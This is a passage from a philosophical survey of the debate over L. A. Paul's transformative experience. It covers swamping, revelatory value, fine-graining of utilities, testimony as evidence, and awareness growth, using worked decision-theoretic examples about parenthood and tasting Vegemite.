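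Villiger sides with Paul, defending in a 2023 article the claim that an outcome's unknown felt value can always swamp the values a person can assess. "Always" seems too strong. A man who believes a war is unjust can refuse to fight in it however exhilarating he might find combat, and Bykvist notes in a 2015 review of *Transformative Experience* that Paul accepts such choices as possibly rational. Villiger himself finds it unclear in which choices swamping can occur.

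Paul thinks that for high-stakes choices like parenthood, her critics must identify something that would outweigh the felt value, whatever it turned out to be. That is hard to do when some new parents feel elation and others fall into depression. But reports of these reactions are also evidence of how common each one is. The possibility that the felt value will outweigh everything else doesn't by itself give the woman deciding whether to have a child a reason to ignore that evidence.

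### Whether parenthood is a new kind of experience

A childless person may also be able to use her own past experiences to narrow the range. Besides the case of raising a much younger sibling, Harman argues that watching a close friend or relative become a parent provides some evidence of what it is like. Krishnamurthy goes further and says that people can know what having a child is like from similar types of experiences.

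Sharadin (2015) offers a more general argument in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*. He holds that the felt character of an experience *supervenes* on its other features together with what the person is like, so it can't differ unless one of those does. A prospective parent can find out that parents sleep badly and spend a great deal, and she may know well how she copes with tiredness and debt. According to Sharadin, she can then form reasonable expectations about how parenthood will feel, and these are enough to make the ordinary way of choosing rational.

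Supervenience alone wouldn't establish this. Many physicalists hold that physical facts determine what seeing red is like and still doubt that Mary could imagine it from those facts. Sharadin's case is stronger for the parts of parenthood that a person has already experienced elsewhere. Someone who has been through months of broken sleep doesn't have to deduce how it feels, but she has less basis for judging what the experiences new to her will be like.

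Paul maintains that having one's own child adds something substantial to the experience of caring for other people's. Babysitting may teach someone how to hold a baby, but it doesn't produce the hormonal changes that come with carrying, bearing and nursing one. Paul also compares one's own child to an original artwork, whose value comes partly from its origins. This comparison is less convincing than the biological point, because a perfect copy of a painting can look exactly like the original. A difference in origin may therefore matter a great deal without changing how something is experienced.

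In *Transformative experiences: a discussion with L. A. Paul and Paul Bloom*, a blog exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman, Paul says the new element in having a child is the attachment between parent and child. This attachment changes the parent's preferences in a distinctive way and depends partly on the particular child. She therefore thinks a first child would still be transformative for someone who has nieces or has babysat, but she is undecided about a second child.

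Paul also says, in her reply to Harman, that parenthood may not be transformative for someone who has raised a sibling. The two positions are compatible if raising a sibling can create an attachment close to a parent's and babysitting usually can't.

Paul makes a larger concession in the afterword to her book where, according to Bykvist's review, she comes to think it more plausible that only some features of how an experience feels affect its subjective value. Someone who has gone without sleep, loved deeply and been devoted to someone vulnerable might then be able to judge roughly how good parenthood would be for her, even if much about it would be new. Paul therefore has to show both that parenthood feels like nothing else and that its value depends on the part that is new. Her best candidate for that part is the attachment to one's own child.

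### Choosing in order to discover

Paul allows that people can make these choices rationally, but proposes that they ask a different question. Instead of trying to judge how good life as a parent would be, a person should ask whether she wants to discover what it is like, however it turns out. Paul calls the value of finding out *revelatory value*. *Reply to Symposiasts* describes the choice as one about which self to discover, since becoming a parent may also change what a person cares about. On this view, someone who declines is choosing to remain who she is, without claiming to know that she would be unhappy as a parent.

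Critics have asked why revelatory value should be exempt from swamping. If the felt value of parenthood might be −50, a person who assigns 5 to discovering what parenthood is like has no more reason to rely on that 5 than on the other values she already knows. Villiger reports that nobody has yet given a reason for treating revelatory value differently.

It is also unclear what sort of value revelatory value is. If it comes from how the discovery feels, the chooser can't know it before she makes the discovery. Paul might reply that discoveries feel similar enough for a person to judge a new one by earlier ones. But Bykvist found that learning how Vegemite tastes felt quite different from learning what it is like to be a parent. He adds that if people can extrapolate from one discovery to another, Paul needs to explain why they can't extrapolate from familiar experiences to parenthood itself.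 If revelatory value doesn't depend on how the discovery feels, it belongs with the other values that Paul considers insufficient to settle the choice.

Revelatory value is also little help to someone deciding between two unfamiliar lives, since both offer a discovery. Paul answers that such a person must choose to discover one kind of life over the other. This correctly describes the person's situation but gives her no way to decide which life to prefer.

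Bykvist thinks the proposal works for a narrow class of choices. If someone can try durian safely and nothing else is at stake, it makes sense to try it just to find out how it tastes. But someone who said he became a father or went to war to find out how it felt would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed. Those choices affect other people and put much of the chooser's own welfare at risk. Paul could reply that she is recommending openness to an unknown life, which is more serious than curiosity about a flavour. Even so, a parent's reasons should surely include the child's prospects, which revelatory value leaves out.

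Bykvist instead treats the wish to know what something is like as one desire among others. People who are curious about durian want to know how it tastes, and they rarely care how it feels to find out. A person can know she has this desire before having the experience, and can weigh it against her other concerns without reformulating the decision. If knowing the taste of Vegemite is worth 2 to our chooser, the value of betting and seeing heads becomes *x* + 2, and the bet is worth taking when *x* is above −1 instead of 1. She still needs some idea of how likely *x* is to be above −1.

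## The reply that unknown utility is ordinary uncertainty

Someone who bets on a coin doesn't know how it will land, and expected-utility theory deals with this by having her assign a credence to each result. Pettigrew argues that she can treat her own utilities in the same way. If our chooser doesn't know what Vegemite toast is worth to her, she can assign one credence to its being worth 4, another to its being worth −3, and so on. On this view, Paul's problem is another case of the uncertainty the theory was designed to handle.

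### Moving the unknown utility into the states

This reply, known as *fine-graining*, changes the list of states. The state "heads" becomes several states, each of which also specifies the chooser's utility for the toast. If only two utilities are possible, the table for the bet looks like this:

| | Heads, toast worth 4 | Heads, toast worth −3 | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 4 | −3 | −1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

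She now knows the utility in every cell because the column heading gives it, and her ignorance affects only her credences. If she thinks 4 and −3 are equally likely, the bet is worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × (−3) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25, and she should decline. If she is more than about 57 per cent confident that the toast is worth 4, she should bet. The bet is now worth taking if the average of the possible values of *x*, weighted by her credences, is above 1, whereas previously *x* itself had to be above 1.

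In general, let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the utility functions she might have over the original outcomes. Each original state $S$ divides into $n$ new ones, and the utility of doing $A$ in the state where $S$ holds and her utility function is $u_i$ is simply $u_i(A \,\&\, S)$. Her expected utility is then

$$EU(A) = \sum_{S}\sum_{i} P(S \,\&\, \text{my utility function is } u_i \,\|\, A) \times u_i(A \,\&\, S)$$

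This is the original formula with more terms. It does assume that there is already a fact about which utility function is hers.

In a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, Pettigrew argues that the chooser doesn't need to list the ways Vegemite might taste, because the formula uses only utilities, and utilities are numbers. Dividing the states by taste may seem more natural, and he compares Vegemite with a room in which a visitor will either receive £5 or lose £5. The visitor can list both results and knows what each is worth to him. Vegemite might taste like something the chooser has eaten before, but it might also taste like nothing she has ever eaten, and then she can't list the possible tastes. She can still narrow down the utilities, because Vegemite will be better than severe pain and not as good as seeing someone she loves happy.

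She still needs credences, and it is unclear what they should be without evidence. The *principle of indifference* tells her to divide her credence equally among the possibilities, but the result depends on how she lists them. If the toast is worth either 4 or −3, the average is 0.5 and she should decline the bet. If she adds 3 as another value, the average is about 1.3 and she should accept, although she has learned nothing about Vegemite. Pettigrew admits the difficulty but points out that it also arises outside new experiences. Someone who knows only that a handkerchief is red or blue can lower their credence in red by dividing blue into light and dark. He is right, but this means fine-graining is of little use to a chooser until she has some evidence.

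### When most parents are glad and the answer is no

Pettigrew's later paper applies the method to a person deciding whether to adopt a child, who is certain that the application would succeed. Suppose that 10 per cent of parents value parenthood at 10, more than any other experience in their lives. Another 60 per cent value it at 3, which makes it good but no better than close friendship or a successful career. The remaining 30 per cent value it at −12 and would rather not have had it. If the applicant adopts these proportions as her credences, adopting is worth

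0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If remaining childless is worth 0, then under the theory she should not apply, even though 70 per cent of the parents in the example value being parents. Expected utility depends on how much people gain or lose as well as how many do, and here the minority lose far more than most of the majority gain. If the worst value were −9 instead of −12, adopting would be worth 0.1 and she should apply. The answer therefore depends on how bad parenthood is for those who dislike it, and asking parents only whether they are glad to have had children won't reveal that.

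It also depends on what she is comparing parenthood with. Someone who would value a childless life at −2 should apply, since −0.8 is better. Villiger (2021), in *A rational route to transformative decisions*, argues that the debate has neglected the alternative. He describes Ann, who gets terrible migraines when her blood sugar falls. In the Indonesian countryside she feels it falling, and the only food for sale is durian, which she has never tasted. Eating it is rational, because at worst it would leave her only slightly worse off than going without. If she were in town and neither hungry nor curious, she could rationally refuse the same fruit.

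Villiger also thinks that a person with no specific evidence about parenthood still knows that the worst experiences are further from neutral than the best. If she spreads her credence evenly over the whole range of utilities, the average is below zero, so she can rationally remain childless if she is content with that life. However, the same reasoning would lead contented people to refuse every unfamiliar experience that might turn out well or badly. Villiger limits the argument to people who lack more specific evidence, and few prospective parents have so little.

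### The value of being able to stop

The adoption example assumes that the applicant has to live with the result. Suppose instead that she could try parenthood and, if it turned out to be worth −12 to her, abandon it and return to 0. The option would then be worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8

before subtracting the cost of trying. Her credences and her utilities for parenthood are the same as before, but she should now try it if the trial costs less than 2.8. Being able to stop is worth 3.6 to her, the difference between 2.8 and −0.8. She doesn't need to get all the way back to 0 for this to help. If stopping left her at −5, the trial would still be worth 1.3 before costs.

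New foods are close to this ideal. A person can take one bite of Vegemite toast, find it disgusting and leave the rest, having lost very little. She learns most of what she wanted to know from that bite, and it is unlikely to change what she cares about. So it is often sensible to try a food that one will probably dislike.

None of this is true of having a child. A parent who gives up a child doesn't return to her earlier life, and the child may suffer for it. Nor do the first weeks tell her much about the next twenty years. They may also create an attachment that makes her unwilling to stop, so that her preferences have changed by the time she can judge the trial. Looking after a friend's baby for a weekend is easy to reverse, but it leaves out the attachment that Paul considers the new element in parenthood.

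Reversibility is a matter of degree. In their online discussion, Paul Bloom gave taking LSD as an example of an irreversible change, and Gelman wondered whether it is more irreversible than any other decision in life. In one sense nothing is reversible, because someone who has tasted Vegemite can't go back to never having tasted it. The trial is still valuable because it lets her avoid most of the bad consequences, which she can do without undoing the experience.

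### Knowing how good it is without knowing what it is like

When a trial isn't possible, the chooser has to get her credences from somewhere else, so fine-graining relies on the claim that a person can have evidence of how good an experience would be for her without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa give the fullest defence of this claim in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015). They begin by separating what an experience is like from its value. Two people can value the same taste differently, as when Mary prefers sugar to salt and her guard prefers salt.

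They then imagine that Mary, still in her black-and-white room, reads about a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet. Everyone who enters has an experience that almost nobody has had before. Thousands of customers have tried it, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, and it would be rational for her to go in.

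If the description is right, not knowing what an experience is like doesn't by itself prevent a person from assigning it a value. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul agrees it can be rational to rely on testimony in this case. She also agrees about a simpler version of the durian choice, in which half of those who try the fruit quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. She objects that people who have had experiences such as parenthood disagree much more widely about the value of those experiences.

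*Testimony* is one of three sources of evidence that Dougherty and colleagues describe. It is rarely as clear as in the Mystery Closet. They imagine Mary reading that many people consider durian a delicacy and a minority find it disgusting, while her guards tell her that it is nothing special. She can't tell how large the minority is or how much pleasure a "delicacy" provides. Even if others put a number on an experience, they may not be using her scale.

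Parents may also misreport whether they value parenthood. Pettigrew acknowledges in his post that some societies put parents under strong pressure to say they do, but he replies that a chooser can allow for this. Suppose 70 per cent of parents say they value parenthood, including everyone who does and a third of those who don't. Then 55 per cent value it, because 55 plus a third of the remaining 45 is 70. The chooser can easily make this correction if she knows how often people misreport, but that is hard to find out.

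Another source of evidence is the behaviour of those having the experience. A dog that bounds along a beach, chases a gull and wags its tail is plainly enjoying itself, although no human knows what being a dog is like. Mary has never drunk alcohol, but she can watch film of a drunk person laughing with friends and see that they are enjoying themselves. Such behaviour is good evidence of whether an experience is pleasant while it lasts, but weaker evidence of what a whole way of life is worth, since a parent may look exhausted and still think the life worthwhile.

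The third source is *partial resemblance*. If Mary learns that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, like soy sauce, parmesan or anchovies, and she has hated every such food she has eaten, she can expect to dislike it. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves watching children develop has some grounds for predicting how much he would value being a parent. Unlike the other two sources, resemblance gives the chooser evidence about her own tastes, but this evidence is weakest for experiences that are least like any she has had.

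Dougherty and colleagues conclude that Paul's cases combine ignorance of what a particular experience is like with ignorance of which of several experiences one will have, for instance whether one's first sight of red will be frightening or delightful. The second kind of ignorance can occur without the first. Someone leaving work under a grey sky may not know whether she will walk home wet or dry, although she knows what both are like. They think Mary's choice looks difficult because of the second kind, which decision theory exists to deal with.

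Dougherty and colleagues add that without a distinction of this sort, Paul's argument would apply to almost every decision. If Mary accepts a first date, there is a small chance that she will eventually become a parent as a result, so under the theory she would need a utility for parenthood before she could say yes. Paul has since limited her claim to high-stakes choices. Dougherty and colleagues accept that these are difficult, but they blame thin or confusing evidence, which can make any choice difficult. They borrow an example from Adam Elga in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident one should be that the next object will be toothpaste, even though one knows what toothpaste is like.

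Defenders of this reply seem right that people can estimate the value of experiences they have never had. They are less convincing when they say that novelty makes the estimate no harder. A person choosing between familiar foods can rely on her memory of eating them as well as on what others say. When the experience is new, she lacks that memory, which is the evidence most directly about her. The remaining evidence may be enough for choosing a new food but much too little for deciding whether to have a child.

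### Whether it is inauthentic to rely on statistics

In a comment on Pettigrew's post, Paul accepts that fine-graining works formally, but she calls it "normatively unacceptable" for high-stakes choices and poses a dilemma. If knowing the utility number is enough, a prospective parent faces an enormous range of possible numbers that she can't narrow by imagining herself as a parent, and having a child becomes like rolling a many-sided die. If she must also understand what the number stands for in lived experience, she can't use the theory, because she can't have that understanding in advance.

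Pettigrew accepts the first option. He thinks one strength of decision theory is that it requires only an outcome's utility and probability, which lets people compare very different outcomes. He agrees that the uncertainty is large, but says the same is true of many medical treatments, and that statistics can reduce it in both cases.

Paul objects that decisions based on such statistics would be inauthentic. She compares them to following a moral code one hasn't made one's own, or a group's values that one doesn't share, and warns of a future determined by "Big Data or Big Morality". In one of her examples, Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable, and Paul finds it bizarre that she has one because of evidence that it would maximise her utility.

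Pettigrew replies that using other people's reports as evidence is different from deferring to them. Suppose a survey finds that 70 per cent of respondents assign a high utility to being a parent, and a reader becomes 70 per cent confident that she would too. She then learns that the respondents' values differ drastically from hers in every other part of life. She would stop relying on the survey, because she was using it only to find out about herself. Someone who wanted to follow the majority would have no reason to stop. Dougherty and colleagues likewise think Anne has merely changed her mind about how good parenthood would be for her. They suggest that "first-personal" is ambiguous between deciding by imagining an experience and deciding in order to satisfy one's own preferences. Authenticity may plausibly require the second, but a person can do that using testimony.

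This is a good answer to the charge that Anne ignores her own preferences. Paul can still say that Anne doesn't understand why the life would be good for her, even if she is right to expect that it would be. That is a loss, but it doesn't make the choice irrational. Villiger similarly says that authenticity isn't in itself a criterion of rational choice.

Paul also allows an exception that weakens the objection. According to Villiger's survey, she accepts that a person can rationally and authentically refuse heroin without imagining its effects if science shows with very high accuracy that they would be bad for that person. She calls this *reflective replacement*. But if sufficiently accurate evidence can replace imagination, using evidence about other people isn't inauthentic as such. Heroin differs from parenthood partly in how well the evidence predicts an individual's response. Villiger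 also reports that nobody has yet satisfactorily defined what an authentic decision requires, and the dispute continues. In the conference paper *When we really need decision theory. Transformative experiences and decisions*, Scotto defends fine-graining against the same charge.

### The chooser who may be an exception

Sarah Moss accepts the enlarged list of states but rejects the use of credences that don't amount to knowledge. In her book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, she proposes that people believe and know "probabilistic content" rather than ordinary propositions (Easwaran 2018, in a review of the same name). On this view, a person can know that a coin is 60 per cent likely to land heads. Pettigrew illustrates this with two people who both have a credence of 0.6 in heads. One knows how the coin is biased. The other trusts an expert who, this time, made the number up and happened to get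 it right. Only the first knows that heads is 60 per cent likely.

Moss holds that a credence can give someone a reason to act only if it counts as knowledge. As in her childbirth example, the figures for parents in general may not hold for the applicant's own group, such as adoptive parents. With so much at stake, the applicant would have to rule this out for her credences of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to count as knowledge, and she can't. Little is at stake in trying Vegemite, so she can ignore such differences, and Moss and Paul both think she may rely on what other people say about it.

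Moss's view can greatly change what the theory recommends. Let *r* be the probability that parenthood is worth −12 to the applicant, and keep the probabilities of the other two values in the ratio of 1 to 6, so that those values average 4. Adopting is then worth 4(1 − *r*) − 12*r*, or 4 − 16*r*, which is above zero when *r* is below 0.25. Suppose she knows only that *r* is between 0.1 and 0.5. The value of adopting then ranges from 2.4 to −4. A liberal rule permits an act if at least one credence in the range supports it, so she may apply or not. A conservative rule permits an act only if every credence in the range supports it, so it permits neither option, although she has to take one of them.

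Pettigrew argues that this doesn't really defend Paul. A doctor whose treatment cures 98 per cent of patients also can't rule out that the patient in front of her belongs to an unusual group. The difficulty would then have no special connection to new experiences or to decisions about one's own life, but Paul thinks it is connected to both.

He also thinks Moss misidentifies what is wrong with copying the survey's proportions. If the applicant realises that a subgroup might matter and can't rule out that she belongs to it, her credences are unjustified as well as falling short of knowledge. But she can correct them. Suppose she is an anxious person, and thinks it equally likely that the proportion of anxious parents who value parenthood at −12 is 0.3 or 0.5. Her own credence in −12 should then be 0.4, which takes both possibilities into account without ruling out either. Adopting is then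 worth −2.4, if her credences in the other values keep their ratio.

Moss could answer that these corrected credences still aren't knowledge, because the applicant may have a relevant trait she has never thought of. Pettigrew considers this too demanding. When the stakes are high, that standard would mean hardly anyone could know that rain in the next ten minutes is at least 50 per cent likely, since hardly anyone knows all the causes of rain. He also denies that knowledge is always the ideal, because a justified belief that rain is at least 90 per cent likely may be better than knowledge that it is at least 50 per cent likely.

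Pettigrew has the better argument about using credences, but his last reply concedes a good deal about their limits. He notes that the evidence usually justifies a range of credences and that standard theory lets a person adopt any of them. Standard theory therefore permits the same acts that Moss permits under the liberal rule. If *r* could reasonably be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the applicant can apply decision theory, but it will allow her to do whichever she likes.

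### Trusting a desire

One way to narrow the range is to ask whether the person wants the experience. Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, argues that someone who desires a transformative outcome can rationally choose it if three conditions hold:

1. She knows from earlier choices that when she has desired such outcomes, living through them has on the whole been good for her.
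2. She knows from testimony that people who desired this particular outcome found living through it good.
3. The outcome's value apart from how it feels is at least as great as the whole value of the alternative.

The first two conditions give her reason to expect the felt value to be above zero. If so, it can only add to an option that is already at least as good as the alternative, so swamping is no longer a danger. The third condition prevents a desire from justifying too much. A woman who longs to burn the car of someone who wronged her may have good reason to think she would enjoy it, but burning it is wrong, so not burning it is probably better overall.

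Villiger supports the second condition with research by Su, who found that parents who had intended to have children were about as satisfied with their lives as childless people, and significantly more satisfied than parents who hadn't. He acknowledges that intending to have a child isn't quite the same as wanting one. He also cites Orna Donath's interviews with mothers who regretted having children. Of the 13 whose decisions she describes, 11 either hadn't wanted a child for its own sake or hadn't deliberated at all. Some had given in to a husband who threatened divorce. These cases suggest that it matters why a person wants a child, but since Donath interviewed only mothers with regrets, they can't show how often such reasons lead to regret.

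Villiger thinks his approach avoids the charge of inauthenticity because the person begins with what she wants and whether her desires have been reliable. She turns to others only to check whether her desires are reliable for this choice too. This is more personal than copying a survey, and it gives her some evidence about which group she belongs to. In the adoption example, if only 10 per cent of those who wanted a child for its own sake value parenthood at −12, and the shares of people holding the other two values keep their ratio, the expected value for someone who wants a child for its own sake is 2.4 instead of −0.8.

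The first condition is the hardest to meet. Most people have made few transformative choices, and someone whose wishes to emigrate and to change career both turned out well has only two cases as evidence, neither of them much like having a child. A record of such desires usually turning out well also isn't enough. In Pettigrew's example, parenthood turns out well for 70 per cent of parents, but its expected utility is still below zero. The person therefore needs evidence of how bad the failures are as well as how rare they are, and if acting on her own desires has never turned out very badly, she will have to get that evidence from other people.

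## The view that some possible outcomes cannot yet be conceived

Fine-graining requires the chooser to list the ways an outcome might turn out, if only by the utilities she might assign to it, and to divide her credence among them. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that a prospective parent can't complete this list. Unlike someone waiting for a coin to land heads or tails, she doesn't know which experiences are possible, let alone which she will have. They agree with Paul that this is a radical gap in her knowledge, but they deny that it makes rational choice impossible.

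They use the term *awareness growth* for when a person comes to conceive of possibilities she could not specify before. It can happen by *expansion*, when she discovers a new value of a familiar variable. A new parent who thought she knew every degree of tiredness may discover another, in which she is exhausted but still functions reasonably well. It can also happen by *refinement*, when she discovers a variable she had overlooked. She may realise, for instance, that her enjoyment of other people's company as a parent depends on how sociable her child is.

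Steele and Stefánsson argue for this description mainly by elimination. If the prospective parent merely didn't know which of several experiences she would have, she would face the ordinary uncertainty that decision theory was designed for. They think even an inability to settle on precise probabilities would be too ordinary to explain why Paul's cases seem special. This argument should persuade someone who already agrees that the cases are special. Dougherty and colleagues don't agree, because they think limited and confusing evidence explains the difficulty well enough.

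A friend could explain both examples, the odd kind of tiredness and the difference between sociable and unsociable children, to a childless woman in a couple of sentences. She could then add them to her list without having a child. If Paul is right, no friend could convey the taste of Vegemite or a parent's attachment in this way. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people can have limited awareness of any novel course of action, whether or not the gap concerns how something feels. Their model therefore covers Paul's worry, but it also covers many gaps that a good conversation would fill.

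### A column for what she cannot specify

A prospective parent who believes she has thought of everything relevant would draw up a table like this, where *p* stands for becoming a parent, *c* for remaining childless, and each *s* for a state of the world:

| | $s_1$ | … | $s_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become a parent | $p(s_1)$ | … | $p(s_n)$ |
| Remain childless | $c(s_1)$ | … | $c(s_n)$ |

She takes the states to cover every possibility, and she takes each outcome to include every detail that matters to her choice. If she suspects that she has missed something, her table looks different:

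| | $E_1$ | … | $E_n$ | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a parent | $p(E_1)$ | … | $p(E_n)$ | $p(??)$ |
| Remain childless | $c(E_1)$ | … | $c(E_n)$ | $c(??)$ |

Each *E* is now an event, a set of states she may not be able to tell apart. Refinement would divide these columns further. The last column is a *catch-all*, an event that stands for whatever possibilities she can't yet specify. Expansion would replace it with events she can describe.

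The catch-all covers only what the chooser herself suspects she is missing. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate this in their book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) with a conservationist in 1920s Australia who is deciding whether to release a moth to control an invasive cactus. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. We can see that it might also become a pest, but if that kind of surprise has never crossed her mind, her own table has no column for it. (The real moth did destroy the cactus.)

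A chooser's preferences can show what value she gives the catch-all. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.8 that one of the events she can describe will occur, and she thinks that if one does, becoming a parent will be better than remaining childless by 3 points on average. Yet she prefers to remain childless. If she maximises expected utility, she must think that parenthood would be worse by more than 12 points if the catch-all occurred, since at exactly 12 points she would be indifferent: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−12) = 0. Her preferences are consistent, and they show how pessimistic she is about what she can't foresee.

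This inference works only if she regards some events as fully described, so that she can compare her preferences with and without the catch-all. If she suspects that every event on her list divides further according to some factor she can't name, she can't make this comparison. Steele and Stefánsson therefore say that the method doesn't work for that kind of refinement.

It also doesn't help a woman who is still deciding. She has no overall preference from which to infer the value, and if she had one, she would no longer need the value to form it. As Steele and Stefánsson recognise, Paul wants to know on what basis someone could assign the value in the first place.

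### Deferring to a more aware self

Their answer is that the chooser should ask how someone exactly like her, except for being more aware, would judge the outcome. They call the principle behind this *Awareness Reflection*. It says that her present value for an outcome, on the supposition that she will value it in a certain way once her awareness has grown and nothing else about her has changed for the worse, should be that later value. Let *v* be her present value function and $v^+$ a value function she might have later, and write $[v^+]$ for the proposition that she will have it after such a growth in awareness. Then, for every option *f* and every event *E*, including the catch-all,

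$$v(f(E) \mid [v^+]) = v^+(f(E)).$$

The principle is modelled on one that Bas van Fraassen proposed for beliefs in 1984. It doesn't by itself give her a value to use now, because she doesn't know which later values she will have. To derive one, Steele and Stefánsson add four conditions:

- She is sure that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change.
- She expects her probabilities for the events, including the catch-all, to remain the same.
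- Exactly one of the later value functions she has in mind, $v_1^+, \dots, v_z^+$, will turn out to be hers.
- She doesn't care which of them it is.

A rule of Richard Jeffrey's says that the value of a proposition is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Applied to the possible later value functions, this gives

$$v(f(E)) = \sum_{i=1}^{z} P([v_i^+] \mid f(E)) \times v(f(E) \,\&\, [v_i^+]).$$

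Since she doesn't care which values she ends up with, the value of the outcome together with $[v_i^+]$ is the same as its value on the supposition of $[v_i^+]$. Awareness Reflection says that this equals $v_i^+(f(E))$. The result is

$$v(f(E)) = \sum_{i=1}^{z} P([v_i^+]) \times v_i^+(f(E)).$$

Her present value for the outcome is therefore the average of her possible later values for it, weighted by her credence in each.

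The last step also assumes that choosing *f* would tell her nothing about which values she will come to have, although this isn't one of the four conditions. This assumption and the requirement that she be sure her awareness will grow both fit parenthood poorly, because only one of her options is likely to make her awareness grow in the relevant way. Steele and Stefánsson suggest a more general version, in which she takes the average while supposing that her awareness grows. A woman who will remain childless can then still ask what a more aware version of herself would think.

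In the case of the Vegemite bet, suppose the chooser has a credence of 0.4 that the toast tastes like salty stock, which would be worth 3 to her, and 0.3 that it tastes like burnt gravy, which would be worth −2. The remaining 0.3 goes to a taste she can't describe. She thinks it 60 per cent likely that, once she knew that taste, she would value it at 5, and 40 per cent likely that she would value it at −5. The catch-all is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1, and the toast is worth

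0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9.

The bet is worth taking only if the toast is worth more than 1, so she should decline. If she were 70 per cent confident of liking the indescribable taste, the catch-all would be worth 2 and the toast 1.2, so she should accept.

The calculation changes if her probabilities might change too. Suppose she thinks 5 and −5 equally likely, so the formula gives the catch-all a value of 0. But she also expects to give the taste a probability of 0.5 if she comes to value it at 5, and 0.1 if she comes to value it at −5. The average probability is still 0.3. In their appendix, Steele and Stefánsson handle such cases by averaging the products of probability and value, which here gives 0.5 × (0.5 × 5) + 0.5 × (0.1 × (−5)) = 1. The catch-all now adds 1 to the value of the toast, so a chooser who averaged the values alone would wrongly decline the bet.

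### Why defer

The argument for deferring is that if a person expects to think differently once she is more aware, and doesn't expect to be worse off in any other respect, she has no reason to wait before changing her mind. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who wants to go to the beach but expects that she would prefer to stay at home if she could think of a kind of weather she has overlooked. Given her current preference, she should be willing to pay now to stop herself from staying at home later, but that would mean paying to act on less information, which seems irrational.

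They point out that paying to restrict one's later choices isn't always irrational. A father who remembers the sleepless nights with his toddlers may have a vasectomy so that he can't give in to a later wish for another child. He can reasonably trust his present preference because he remembers what small children are like more vividly now than he will later. The argument therefore works only if the later self is better informed and the experience hasn't changed the person in other ways.

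Paul may have another reason not to accept the argument. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Steele and Stefánsson say that, strictly speaking, the principle should require only that the present value be neither higher nor lower than the more aware one. Someone who has no present value meets this requirement. Paul says that the prospective parent is in this position, so the weaker principle gives her no reason to assign a value. It rules out values higher or lower than the more aware one, but she needs evidence about her later values before she can assign any value with confidence.

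### How close this is to fine-graining

On Pettigrew's approach, the chooser would divide "heads" into states in which the toast is worth 3, −2, 5 and −5, give them credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.18 and 0.12, and again get 0.9.

Steele and Stefánsson are untroubled by this kind of similarity. They observe in their book that ordinary reasoning is full of vague possibilities. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without considering whether it would be a collision or a flock of swooping magpies. The commuter leaves out the details because they don't matter to the decision, whereas the prospective parent can't supply them. But the same table can represent both decisions, and both people can maximise expected utility in the same way.

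The two approaches differ in what the chooser is uncertain about. In fine-graining, she is estimating what the toast is already worth to her. On Steele and Stefánsson's view, she is predicting what it would be worth to her if she were more aware, so they don't need to assume that there is already a fact about its value to her. Their account therefore better describes someone who can't yet conceive of the outcome. However, it gives her much the same advice, and like fine-graining, it is only as good as the credences she puts into it.

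### Credences about values one cannot foresee

The chooser's inability to conceive of the toast's taste isn't a serious obstacle to her having a credence about how she would value it. She knows what it is to love or hate a taste, and her credence is only about that. Steele and Stefánsson say something similar about belief, noting that a person can predict how a discovery will affect her opinions on familiar matters without predicting the discovery.

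Parenthood is a harder case because a prospective parent's value function covers all her outcomes, including a promotion, an evening with friends and the child's first illness. To list the value functions she might later have, she has to anticipate how parenthood might change how she weighs these outcomes against one another. The principle applies only to later value functions she has already thought of, and she may not have thought of the one she would end up with.

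She must also be able to compare her present and later values on one scale. Steele and Stefánsson assume that the two value functions are comparable, but her preferences at the two times don't establish this, just as two people's preferences don't establish that their values are comparable.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she look for evidence by observing people like her who have had the experience and by considering how earlier surprises turned out. They take the second idea from Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who discuss environmental interventions and propose something like Murphy's law, that unexpected things sometimes happen and are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson would consider narrower classes of decision, such as changes of career, after which a person might have learned that surprises are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad.

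This seems a sensible way to approach an unfamiliar food, since most adults have tried dozens and can remember how they turned out. It is much less useful for deciding whether to have a first child because, as with Villiger's test of past desires, few people have made enough similar decisions to judge from. The answer also depends on which past decisions they count as similar. A woman whose house moves all brought pleasant surprises and whose jobs all brought unpleasant ones could expect either kind from having a child.

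Other parents are a better source, but they report the combined effect of greater awareness and everything else that parenthood did to them. Steele and Stefánsson's principle requires her to separate the two and defer only to a later self who is more enlightened. They think she can always do this because she must have some confidence, however small, that her awareness could grow in an orderly way. That confidence allows her to ask what such a self would think, but it doesn't tell her the answer.

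They concede that the principle may rarely apply, since it covers only later selves who have gained awareness and lost nothing, and only values that the chooser has considered. They are more cautious in their book, where they set aside experiences that transform a person's beliefs or values and say that rationality may not require deference in such cases. A first taste of Vegemite comes close to meeting the conditions, because the chooser learns something and the rest of her life stays the same. Parenthood, the main example in the 2022 paper, is one of the experiences least likely to meet them.

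### How economists model the unknown

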